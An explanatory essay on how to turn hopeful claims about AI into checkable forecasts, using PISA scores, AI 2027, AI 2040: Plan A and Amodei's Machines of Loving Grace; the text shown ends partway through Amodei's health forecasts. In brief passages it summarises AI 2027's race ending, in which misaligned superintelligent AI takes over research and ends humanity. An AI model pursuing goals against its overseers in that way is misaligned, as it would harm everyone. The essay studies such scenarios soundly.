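# Concrete positive scenarios for advanced AI: why optimistic visions are often vague, and what checkable forecasts look like

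## What makes a hopeful claim about AI checkable

Positive scenarios for advanced AI describe how things could turn out well once AI systems match or far exceed people at most intellectual work. Heads of AI companies, researchers, forecasters and entrants in writing contests have written them. Accounts of how advanced AI could go badly often include dates, actors and steps, while positive scenarios more often promise abundance or the end of disease without specifying what anyone would measure and when.

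In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told a story in dated periods starting in mid-2025, with one ending in an AI race and another in a slowdown. They specified that training a fictional model called Agent-1 took 4 × 10^27 operations, 200 times their figure for GPT-4. They wrote this way because "claims about the future are often frustratingly vague", and because concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right.

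In an interview for CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. That claim would be hard to settle in 2035. The end of disease might mean that a treatment exists for every illness, that everyone can get those treatments, or that nobody falls ill at all. And "could be within reach" would be compatible with nothing having happened.

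Optimists can be specific about the near term. Fortune (2026) described Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that Hassabis also leads, as dedicated to "solving" disease, and reported that the company hoped to take its cancer drugs into clinical trials by the end of the year. Outsiders can check whether the company met the second goal by looking up whether a trial has begun.

### Vision, scenario, plan and forecast

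Some arguments about hopeful writing come from mistaking one kind of text for another. Sustainability researchers have terms that help tell them apart. In *Keyterm sheet Visioning*, a teaching sheet from Leuphana, a German university, a scenario describes a possible future, a forecast a probable one and a vision a desirable one. A vision need not include a way to reach that future, as Glessmer (2026) points out in *Currently reading Wiek & Iwaniec (2014)*. By these definitions, "AI will end disease" is a vision with only a vague date.

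A plan adds people who intend to do something, so even a sound plan can fail because nobody carries it out. Backcasting is one way to get from a vision to a plan. It starts from the future you want and works backwards to what has to happen first. Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting* recommends it where current trends are part of the problem and there is enough time for deliberate choice.

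The word "probable" makes the Leuphana definition slightly too narrow, since a meteorologist who gives a 10% chance of rain is forecasting something improbable. From here on, a forecast means a claim about the future with a probability attached, whether high or low.

A vision can be judged by whether people would want to live in it, a plan by whether it would work, and a scenario by whether it is coherent and shows readers something they had missed. Only a forecast is judged by what actually happens. A single text can combine these types. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a scenario that contains many forecasts, and they said it was not a recommendation.

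### The seven parts

Decision analysts test for vague claims by imagining a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but has no judgement. A claim is clear if the clairvoyant could say whether the event happened without asking what the claim means. "AI ended disease" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what almost every word means.

A claim that passes, and that also tells us something about AI, has seven parts:

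1. **Measure**: the quantity that is supposed to change.
2. **Threshold**: the value it has to reach.
3. **Date**: when it has to get there.
4. **Data source and resolution rule**: whose figure settles the matter, and what happens in unclear cases. The forecaster writes this down in advance.
5. **Condition**: the "if" part, such as a level of AI capability or a policy that governments adopt.
6. **Probability**: a number.
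7. **Comparison forecast**: what existing trends alone would lead us to expect.

The first four parts are enough for the clairvoyant to tell whether the claim came true. The probability lets us score the forecaster, and the condition and the comparison forecast connect the result to AI. A claim with all seven parts is a checkable forecast, and if its condition describes favourable circumstances, it is a best-case forecast.

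### A tutor for every child

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that "every child will have an A.I. tutor that is infinitely patient", as well as infinitely compassionate, knowledgeable and helpful (Prakash, 2023). To check a claim like this, we need a measure of learning that covers many countries and is repeated regularly. The obvious candidate is PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. The latest round, PISA 2025, covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies.

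The starting point is poor. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the mean scores across OECD countries were 463 in mathematics, 461 in reading and 482 in science, the lowest so far in all three. Between 2015 and 2025, mathematics fell by 22 points and reading by 28 (OECD, 2026).

Here is one way to rewrite the promise. The 463 is real, the 454 extends a real trend, and the other numbers are illustrative.

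> If, by 31 December 2027, at least 30 of the 38 OECD countries give every pupil aged 12 to 15 free use of an AI tutor that has raised mathematics scores in a randomised trial, there is a 40% chance that the OECD mean score in mathematics in PISA 2029 will be 470 or higher. The score will be taken from the OECD's first volume of PISA 2029 results and averaged over the same countries as the 2025 mean of 463. Three education researchers, named in advance, will decide by majority whether the condition has been met. The comparison forecast is a mean score of 454.

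This is much less inspiring than the original. But take any part away and an argument opens up that no evidence could close.

If a claim about school results doesn't name the *measure*, each side can pick the subject that supports its view. Between 2022 and 2025 the OECD average fell by 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics, and did not change significantly in science. Mathematics scores do seem a narrow way to judge a compassionate tutor, which may do more for a shy pupil's confidence than for their algebra. The remedy is to name a measure of confidence as well.

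Without the *threshold*, noise could decide whether the forecast comes true. PISA tests a sample of students, "like an opinion poll" (Cormann 2026, *International launch of PISA 2025*). The average science score fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025, which the OECD counts as no significant change, so a forecast that scores "will rise" could come true because of a meaningless rise of a point or two. It is safer to state the threshold in points than in years of schooling. A year is worth about 20 points on average, but the estimates behind that average range from around 10 in Serbia to around 25 in the United Kingdom, and the OECD warns against using one figure for every conversion.

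If a forecast has no *date*, anyone defending it can say that a disappointing round came too early. K-12 Dive reports that PISA has moved to a four-year cycle, so the next two rounds are in 2029 and 2033. The 2025 results came out in September 2026, so the 2029 results should appear in 2030. In this example, pupils who sit the test in 2029 would have had their tutor for less than two years. A forecast about pupils who have a tutor throughout childhood needs to name a later round in advance.

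The rule should define the *data source* precisely, because there are several "OECD averages". The change since 2022 is averaged over 35 countries and the long-term trend over 23. The figure for change in science leaves out Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Spain, according to a note in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Insights and Interpretations* (2026). Some countries, including the United States and Canada, also fell short of one or more sampling standards in 2025, and the rule should specify whether they count. It should also cover postponement, because the pandemic delayed the 2021 round until 2022.

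The *condition* is the vaguest part of the tutor promise, because "have" can be read loosely or strictly. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026), 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. If that counts as having a tutor, the promise is almost half fulfilled, and mathematics scores are the lowest on record. If the tutor must be as good as Andreessen imagined, hardly anyone has one yet.

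How pupils use the tool probably matters a good deal too. The OECD found that students who said they did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who said they did. Among frequent users, those who used AI to learn, and whose schools had taught them to judge its output, tended to do better than those without such guidance. These are correlations, and stronger students may simply use AI differently, but they are still a reason for the condition to require a randomised trial rather than a count of accounts. Without the condition, sceptics could respond to a bad result in 2029 by saying that the tutors had failed, while optimists could say that no country had really tried them.

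The *probability* has to be a number because words for probability mean different things to different people. In 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, had meant about 65%, but when he asked colleagues what they had understood by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, Wall Street Journal, 2015). Words like "may" and "could" are worse, because no outcome can refute a forecast that relies on them. Tetlock, a psychologist, gives the example of confidently forecasting that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow, in a passage quoted in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*.

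A figure like 40% can carry information that a vaguer expression would lose. In *Value of Precision*, Mellers, Tetlock, Zeckhauser and co-authors rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the sort of categories that everyday expressions of probability stand for, and accuracy consistently dropped. It is less clear whether this carries over to questions about a transformed economy decades away.

The remaining element, the *comparison forecast*, takes more judgement than it seems to. Extending the ten-year fall of 22 points, or 2.2 points a year, gives about 454 in 2029. Extending only the 9-point fall between 2022 and 2025 gives 451. But mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply, so someone who regards the drop as a one-off shock would expect 463 again. If the 2029 score is 463, the tutors will appear to have added 9 points, 12 points or nothing,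 depending on the comparison. An advocate who chooses the comparison after seeing the score can therefore claim a benefit.

### Forecasts about an unlikely best case

The 40% in the example is a conditional probability: the chance of the outcome in those futures where the condition holds. It is not the chance that scores will reach 470. To get that, we have to add up the futures with the condition and the futures without it:

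P(outcome) = P(condition) × P(outcome given condition) + P(no condition) × P(outcome given no condition)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that 30 countries provide such a tutor in time, and a 2% chance that scores reach 470 if they do not. Then

P(outcome) = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.020 + 0.019 = 0.039

or about 4%. The same person can consistently give 40% to the best-case forecast and 4% to the plain one. A newspaper that reported a 40% chance of soaring scores would have misread the forecast, and so would a critic who took the 4% as a low opinion of AI tutors.

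A forecast conditional on a best case can be accurate even if that best case will probably never come about, but it is hard to check. If the condition fails, the forecast is void, and even if it holds, one result is little evidence of the forecast's accuracy. Tetlock and Gardner mention a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a journalist declared the forecast wrong, although it had left a 25% chance of that. Accuracy can be judged only over many forecasts. Among those that gave a 40% chance and whose conditions came true, the predicted outcome should happen about 40% of the time. The Brier score, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, is a common way to grade such a collection. A forecaster who makes every hopeful forecast conditional on something far-fetched will never build up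 a record, because too few of the conditions will come true.

The condition must not contain the outcome. "If we use AI tutors well, children will learn more" is close to empty, because we would probably judge whether we had used them well by whether the children learned more. Even with a sound condition, the gap between 40% and 2% can't be attributed to the tutors alone, since countries that buy one for every pupil may also hire more teachers. The comparison forecast does not remove this problem, because it extends past trends and doesn't account for the new teachers. Isolating the tutors' contribution would take something like a staggered introduction, with some schools chosen by lot to start earlier.

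### Long stories and the conjunction rule

The tutor claim has one condition and one outcome, but a scenario may have dozens of steps. By the conjunction rule, several events together are never more likely than any one of them. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Its author can be right to feel confident about each step even though the scenario will probably go wrong somewhere.

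Independence is a strong assumption, but the 35% figure needs it only if 90% is the chance of each step taken alone. If 90% is the chance of each step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, the answer is 35% whether or not the steps are connected. Taken alone, steps with a 90% chance each could give the whole story any probability from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if the steps all succeed or fail together, for instance because they all depend on one election, and zero if each step fails in a different tenth of the possible futures, so that one always fails. Steps in stories about AI usually share causes, so 35% may well be too low for chances taken alone, but it is still a better first guess than the 90% that a reader takes from the individual pages.

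Detail therefore makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole, even though the detailed version seems more likely to many readers. This applies to disaster stories as much as hopeful ones, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge it when they call their story "one of many possible futures".

The rule also doesn't show that a good outcome is improbable. It limits the chance of one particular route, and there may be others. For example, eight mutually exclusive routes to the same result, each with a 5% chance, have a combined chance of 40%. Multiplying out the steps of one hopeful scenario therefore can't establish that things will go badly. It is more useful to split a long scenario into its dated steps, give each step its own probability, and score each one when its date arrives.

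## AI 2027 and AI 2040: one team's accounts of failure and of success

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which advanced AI goes badly. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which AI goes well. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean co-wrote both, and each is a story with dated events and technical supplements. Comparing them therefore comes fairly close to a controlled test of whether hopeful accounts of AI have to be vaguer than gloomy ones.

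### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. They had no particular ending in mind, and the first one they reached became the "race" ending. They added the "slowdown" ending later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

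In the race ending, AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, leading by the end of 2027 to a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours, and humanity does not survive. The slowdown ending branches off with a hard reset at a crucial moment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares that reset to a "hail mary pass", included to show that survival is possible in theory. The slowdown ending is hopeful only compared with the race ending. The AI Futures Project sums up AI 2027's prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power" on the website for its later scenario, *AI 2040*.

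Most of the numerical claims are about the AI industry. By mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would be 85%. The leading company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 and $2.5 trillion in 2026, when its annualised revenue would be $55 billion. By the end of 2026, AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast. Outsiders can look up each of these figures or at least try to estimate it.

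In November 2025 the authors added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. With a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so someone can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think that AGI will probably arrive after it.

### The team grades its own predictions

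In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the part of the story set in 2025 with what had happened. They estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast, instead of just marking each prediction right or wrong. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The story had its valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, but that happened in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so reality moved at roughly a third of the story's pace.

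Overall, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, a gain of 2.5 points compared with a predicted 13. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey whose respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

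The 65% figure depends on how you average the predictions. Grouping the 15 predictions into categories gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the categories because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they regard as less central than what AI systems can do. That seems reasonable, and the choice is hard to call self-serving because it gives the lower figure. But publishing an averaging rule with the scenario would have settled in advance which figure to use.

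Two of the measures were hard to grade because data were missing or faulty. One is the "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on it was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because their graph contained an error. The other is the speed-up of AI research. AI Futures Project marked this as behind schedule mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Evidence on the speed-up conflicts. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that AI doubled their coding output. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project conceded that its grade for this measure was arguably too harsh.

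Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but that is less impressive because some were easy to get right. For example, the authors point out that their description of how companies write behavioural rules for their models was already true when they published it. Others used words like "frequently" that readers could grade differently. A few were specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, AI 2027 gave its fictional company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the authors put the real gap at zero to two months.

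Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the grade to update their forecast. In the story, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65% of the story's speed, that step would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that events follow the story's course at a slower pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo do check that assumption first, but a year of benchmark scores and revenue figures provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people or how governments would respond. The grading therefore doesn't test the parts of AI 2027 that make it a story about failure.

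### From an agreement in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

AI 2040 starts with the same danger but changes how governments respond. AI Futures Project calls this response, Plan A, "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and doesn't expect governments to adopt it. Its forecasts of growth, job losses and cures are conditional on adoption.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027 who contributed some of the writing to AI 2040, describes the ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good choices. Everyone else acts in character, and that includes trying to thwart America when it pays to do so. Under those rules the story runs like this:

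- **2028.** AI dominates the US presidential election.
- **2029.** The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and training of new frontier models stops.
- **January 2030.** Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
- **2033.** The US government starts paying every citizen a share of the new wealth.
- **Mid-2030s.** AI reaches the level of the best human experts in every field, and the two countries pause there. They put these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.
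- **2040.** The authors judge that the problem could be solved by about this time. Governments hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence follows.

The deal relies on mutual inspection of data centres, control over the supply of AI chips, and publication of AI research.

Without it, the team expects superintelligence in 2030, according to the *AI 2040* launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the point was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The end date is partly a storytelling device. Alexander writes that superintelligence arrives soon after the handover for narrative flow, and that if the trusted AI systems asked to wait until 2100, people should let them.

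Under the handover, people would keep running everyday policy, while AI systems would get the final say over things like nuclear weapons so that they could refuse an order from someone attempting a coup.

How likely is any of this? In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Multiplying the two gives

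0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04 and 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17

or a chance of between 4% and 17% that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe under it. Kokotajlo's overall view is that the problems will not be solved in time. So the people who wrote one of the most detailed accounts of success don't expect it to come true.

### Growth, jobs, incomes and health

The word "slowdown" is misleading about the economy. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the scenario has growth of 50% in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox give about 85% by 2032–33, after which countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. For the decade as a whole, a footnote that a reader quoted under the launch post has world GDP rising roughly 200-fold, and the real wealth of the average person rising with it. That works out at about 70% a year for ten years. (The footnote originally read "200x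 orders of magnitude", which would have been quite a boom.)

By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" replaces wages, and its size depends on how much computing power the world produces. Alexander reports that it rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme falls in prices.

Paying $1.6 million to each of some 340 million Americans would take about $540 trillion a year, roughly 18 times what the US economy produces now. The dividend also grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would only quadruple in that time. These figures could still be consistent, because the payment could begin as a small share of output, and a dollar in a world of collapsing prices is hard to compare with a dollar today. But what the $1.6 million means then depends almost entirely on how it is adjusted for prices.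 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and has criticised the plan, takes the 2035 figure to be $1 million.

Health gets much less detail than money. Alexander writes that "various diseases get cured". He says an optimist like Marc Andreessen might hope for a cancer cure by 2050, whereas under Plan A it would come by 2035. He also thinks people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100.

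All of these numbers depend on strong assumptions. According to Windfall Trust's summary, the economics supplement assumes that AI will soon be able to replace human researchers, and that work people value because a human does it adds almost nothing to output. It also leaves out most of the frictions that slow an economy down, such as the time firms take to reorganise. Windfall Trust's newsletter contrasts this with a model by Tom Cunningham of METR and co-authors, who estimate that the current returns to using AI in research are rising but still too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

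### Three claims under the seven-part test

Most people who argue about a long scenario never read it, as Mowshowitz remarks. So it makes sense to test the short versions of its claims that circulated in interviews, blogs and newsletters.

| Part | 50% growth in 2032 | 8% of Americans in jobs in 2036–37 | Cancer cures by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Real GDP, country unclear | Share of people with jobs, age range unclear | None |
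| Threshold | 50% | 8% | None |
| Date | 2032 | 2036–37 | 2035 |
| Data source and resolution rule | None | None | None |
| Condition | Governments adopt Plan A in 2029 | Same | Same |
| Probability | None | None | None |
| Comparison forecast | None | None | Loosely, a cure by 2050 |

The growth claim looks like the easiest to repair, because statistics offices already publish GDP, but the resolution rule has to name the index used to calculate real GDP. When some prices collapse, measured growth depends heavily on which year's prices are used. For example, an economy might sell 100 haircuts and 100 robot-made chairs in one year, all at $1, and then 100 haircuts at $1 and 400 chairs at 25 cents the next. At the old prices, output rises from $200 to $500, or 150%. At the new prices, it rises from $125 to $200, or 60%. US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two, which here gives exactly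 100%. In normal times the choice of method changes the growth rate by a fraction of a point, but in the world of AI 2040 it could decide whether the forecast comes true.

The jobs claim has a different problem, which is that 8% employment would be as compatible with a disaster as with a success. It belongs in a best case only if it comes with a claim about incomes. The obvious measure is median household income after tax and transfers, because a few very rich owners of robots could raise the national average on their own. "Having a job" also needs a definition, since someone with a seven-figure dividend who is paid to teach one class a week would count as employed in an ordinary labour survey.

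Like Hassabis's promise to end disease, the claim about cancer leaves unclear whether one new treatment would be enough to make it true, or whether deaths would have to fall.

Growth of 50% would be a huge benefit of AI compared with existing trends, but it wouldn't be a benefit of Plan A, because the authors expect output to grow even faster without the plan's limits. Plan A is meant to improve people's chances of staying alive and free. A fair test would therefore compare the risks with and without the plan, and those are much harder to observe than GDP.

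Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the first part of AI 2027 ten months after publishing it. AI 2040 also contains dates and numbers, but none of its three claims in the table can be checked before 2032. AI 2040 also gives an 80–95% chance that governments never adopt anything like its plan, which would leave all three claims void.

Earlier parts of the story that don't depend on the deal would make better tests. For example, someone could check in November 2028 whether voters named AI the most important issue in the election.

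### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project doesn't expect its plan to happen, but it tells a story in which it does as a way of testing the plan. It calls this practice scenario scrutiny: taking a policy proposal and trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. According to the group, most AI policy proposals fail this test. Either the story is hard to write, or the plan has unpleasant side effects that its supporters hadn't mentioned. The group thinks few people try it because it can embarrass their own side, while doing it to a rival's plan is a lot of work for little gain.

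Writing down what happens in each year of a pause in AI development shows why stopping for fifty years may not be safer than stopping for ten. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before they lapsed, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the agreement with China collapses before anyone has solved alignment, the race starts again, possibly in worse conditions. This is one reason the countries in the story push ahead quickly in the early 2030s instead of simply waiting.

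In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team also defends *AI 2040* by saying that ideas that had looked good on their own repeatedly turned out to clash with another part of the story, so they had to choose.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, would like to see competing plans worked out in the same way, such as an indefinite halt, regulation that starts domestically, or a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He argues that proposals kept abstract to fit many possible futures are hard to compare because nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one.

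This seems right to me about finding contradictions, but a story that survives scrutiny only shows that its authors found one sequence of events with no obvious contradiction.

AI 2040 says little about how likely its path to success is. It also stops examining the plan where it seems most likely to fail. The blogger hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary* that AI 2040 expects the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, but does not explore this further because it assumes that America acts wisely. Csaba Tóth, a reader of the launch post, found another possibility missing, that the US government would simply take over the AI companies. Larsen himself lists American politics among the parts he is least sure of.

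### Too many unlikely steps

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought on first reading the plan that "too many low probability things" had to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that he knew of no better plan. Tyler John had the same first reaction and has not changed his mind. He would still like to see more nimble plans.

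Mowshowitz, who quotes them both, replies that a future without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely. By the conjunction rule, that is true of every detailed story, but it only justifies including unlikely details. The objection still applies to the steps that every version of the plan needs. At a minimum, the United States and China have to reach a deal, the deal has to hold for about a decade, and researchers have to solve alignment before the deal collapses.

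Much of the rest of the scenario could go differently. Larsen says the plan doesn't depend on training resuming in January 2030, because the countries could stay paused longer. Mowshowitz considers the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, argues that a partial or clumsy version would still help. This flexibility is why the 5–20% estimate covers "something like" Plan A rather than the story as written. It also makes the estimate harder to check, because nobody has said how far a real agreement could depart from the plan and still count.

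Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that its alignment step would work at all. He expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the plan's main value is that it might produce enough evidence to persuade governments to stop completely.

### A good future that sounds bleak

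AI 2040 also works as a vision only if people would want to live in the world it describes. Krier calls that world an "administrative utopia" and finds it unimaginative to suppose that a civilisation able to cure cancer would govern its technology through top-down controls. The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that the authors mean to prevent tyranny, but calls their proposals "a recipe for authoritarianism". Many people would not call a country where 8% of people have jobs a success, however large the dividend.

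The team answers the political objection by comparing Plan A with a race, which they expect would leave a handful of people in command of the only superintelligent systems. Under Plan A, more companies and countries would reach the frontier, and the public could see how companies train their models. The team adds that governments can already block or commandeer AI companies, and that the public can't currently see how those decisions are made. Naam and Krier could accept all of this and still reasonably worry about what a future government would do with the new institutions, which would have to last through several elections.

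In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo said that people would feel incredibly wealthy, with cheap goods and new apartment buildings put up by robots. He was less sure about the rest of daily life. He expects today's political factions to dissolve and new ideologies to spread, many of them invented by AI, and he describes the social changes as "some good, some bad". That's honest, but it means the vision has the least detail about the things readers would use to decide whether they like it. It includes a figure for the dividend in 2035 but none for loneliness or for how many people say that their lives are worthwhile, although surveys have measured both for years.

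It may be unfair to ask more of the plan, since its launch post is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", and Alexander says Kokotajlo described it to him as a minimum for politicians to improve on. Whether it looks bleak also depends on the alternative. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that the plan's critics mostly compare it with a world in which AI remains an ordinary technology, while its supporters compare it with one in which superintelligence arrives around 2030. Buterin finds the plan naive, but he thinks every other option is more naive if superintelligence does arrive that soon.

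### Detail that hides weak evidence

Krier first objects to the story form, which fixes its assumptions early and leaves readers to argue within them. He thinks it is "not very hard" to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that a lot of detail creates a false sense of coherence. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan while the authors were writing it, similarly argues in his critique *Selective Optimism* that it's difficult to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism.

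The team largely concedes the second point. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, they write that they wish they had better separated description from recommendation, and they refer readers to a supplement that lists their assumptions. They reject the first point, saying that a coherent story is very difficult to write and that ordinary policy papers are worse because their authors can avoid making any claims about the future.

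Writing a story exposes contradictions between its parts, but not an assumption that every part shares. The economics is the best example. If AI can run the factories that make robots and chips without human help, explosive growth follows almost automatically, and the later chapters fit together well. But consistent details about 2035 are not evidence that AI will be able to run those factories. Krier doubts that it will. He thinks the scenario moves much too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and part of how firms work.

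Ngo suggested removing the dates because readers would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagrees because critics would have mocked the team for leaving them out. Keeping the dates is clearly better for anyone who wants to check the story, but a date can also suggest more knowledge than its author has. Adding a probability would help, because "2032, with a 30% chance" is as easy to check as "2032" and much harder to mistake for confidence.

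In the discussion below the response to Krier, a member of the team suggested that critics say when they expect AI to pass each of a list of specific milestones, even if their answer is "in hundreds of years or never". Buterin went further and proposed agreeing on triggers in advance, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred within a set time, sceptics would become more open to a slowdown; otherwise, the people worried about AI would have to moderate their position. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to such an agreement, because people have crossed many earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

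## Two essays by heads of AI companies: Amodei and Altman

Two well-known hopeful accounts of AI come from the heads of companies that sell it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what the world could look like five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives if everything goes right. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) describes what to expect in 2026, 2027 and the 2030s. The claims in both essays are hard to check, because Amodei gives numbers without calendar dates and Altman gives dates with hardly any numbers.

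### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise, and defines powerful AI by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. For example, it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and do it better than the most capable people.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task.
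- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set the timing aside to ask what would happen after it arrived.

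### Why the geniuses would have to wait

Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, and a research project may similarly gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else.

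Amodei names five factors that may limit what advanced AI can do. Experiments take time, because cells grow at their own pace and many experiments must be done in sequence. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People and institutions impose limits, such as the rules for clinical trials. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these obstacles over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with faster laboratory methods.

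His main forecast comes from applying this to biology:

1. Roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology.
2. These discoveries depend more on talent than on money or waiting. The same few researchers often make several of them.
3. Many of them don't depend on each other, so millions of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel.
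4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often, and ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress.

Amodei is open to the possibility of a thousand years of progress in the same period, but he is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

The second step seems the weakest. Amodei's example is that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. But in the 1980s they had only noticed an odd repeated sequence. They showed in 2007 that it belonged to a bacterial immune system, and had turned it into an editing tool by 2012. Much of the delay went into finding out what the sequence did, which took experiments and other genomes to compare it with. A smarter biologist would probably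 have made these discoveries sooner, but it isn't clear that they would have been ten times faster.

Discoveries also have to become treatments. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. When something works very well, approval can be quick. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks his forecast could still hold if each drug took about a year.

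Amodei is more worried about this in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A typical drug candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. At that speed, no drug that entered the process after powerful AI arrived would reach patients within five years, and only drugs that entered in the first two or three years would reach them within ten. So the forecast also depends on faster approval, which AI companies don't control.

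### From cancer to democracy

If biology speeds up this much, Amodei expects medicine to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and cure most genetic disease. He thinks that cancer deaths and new cancer cases could both fall by 95% or more, and that the human lifespan could double to 150.

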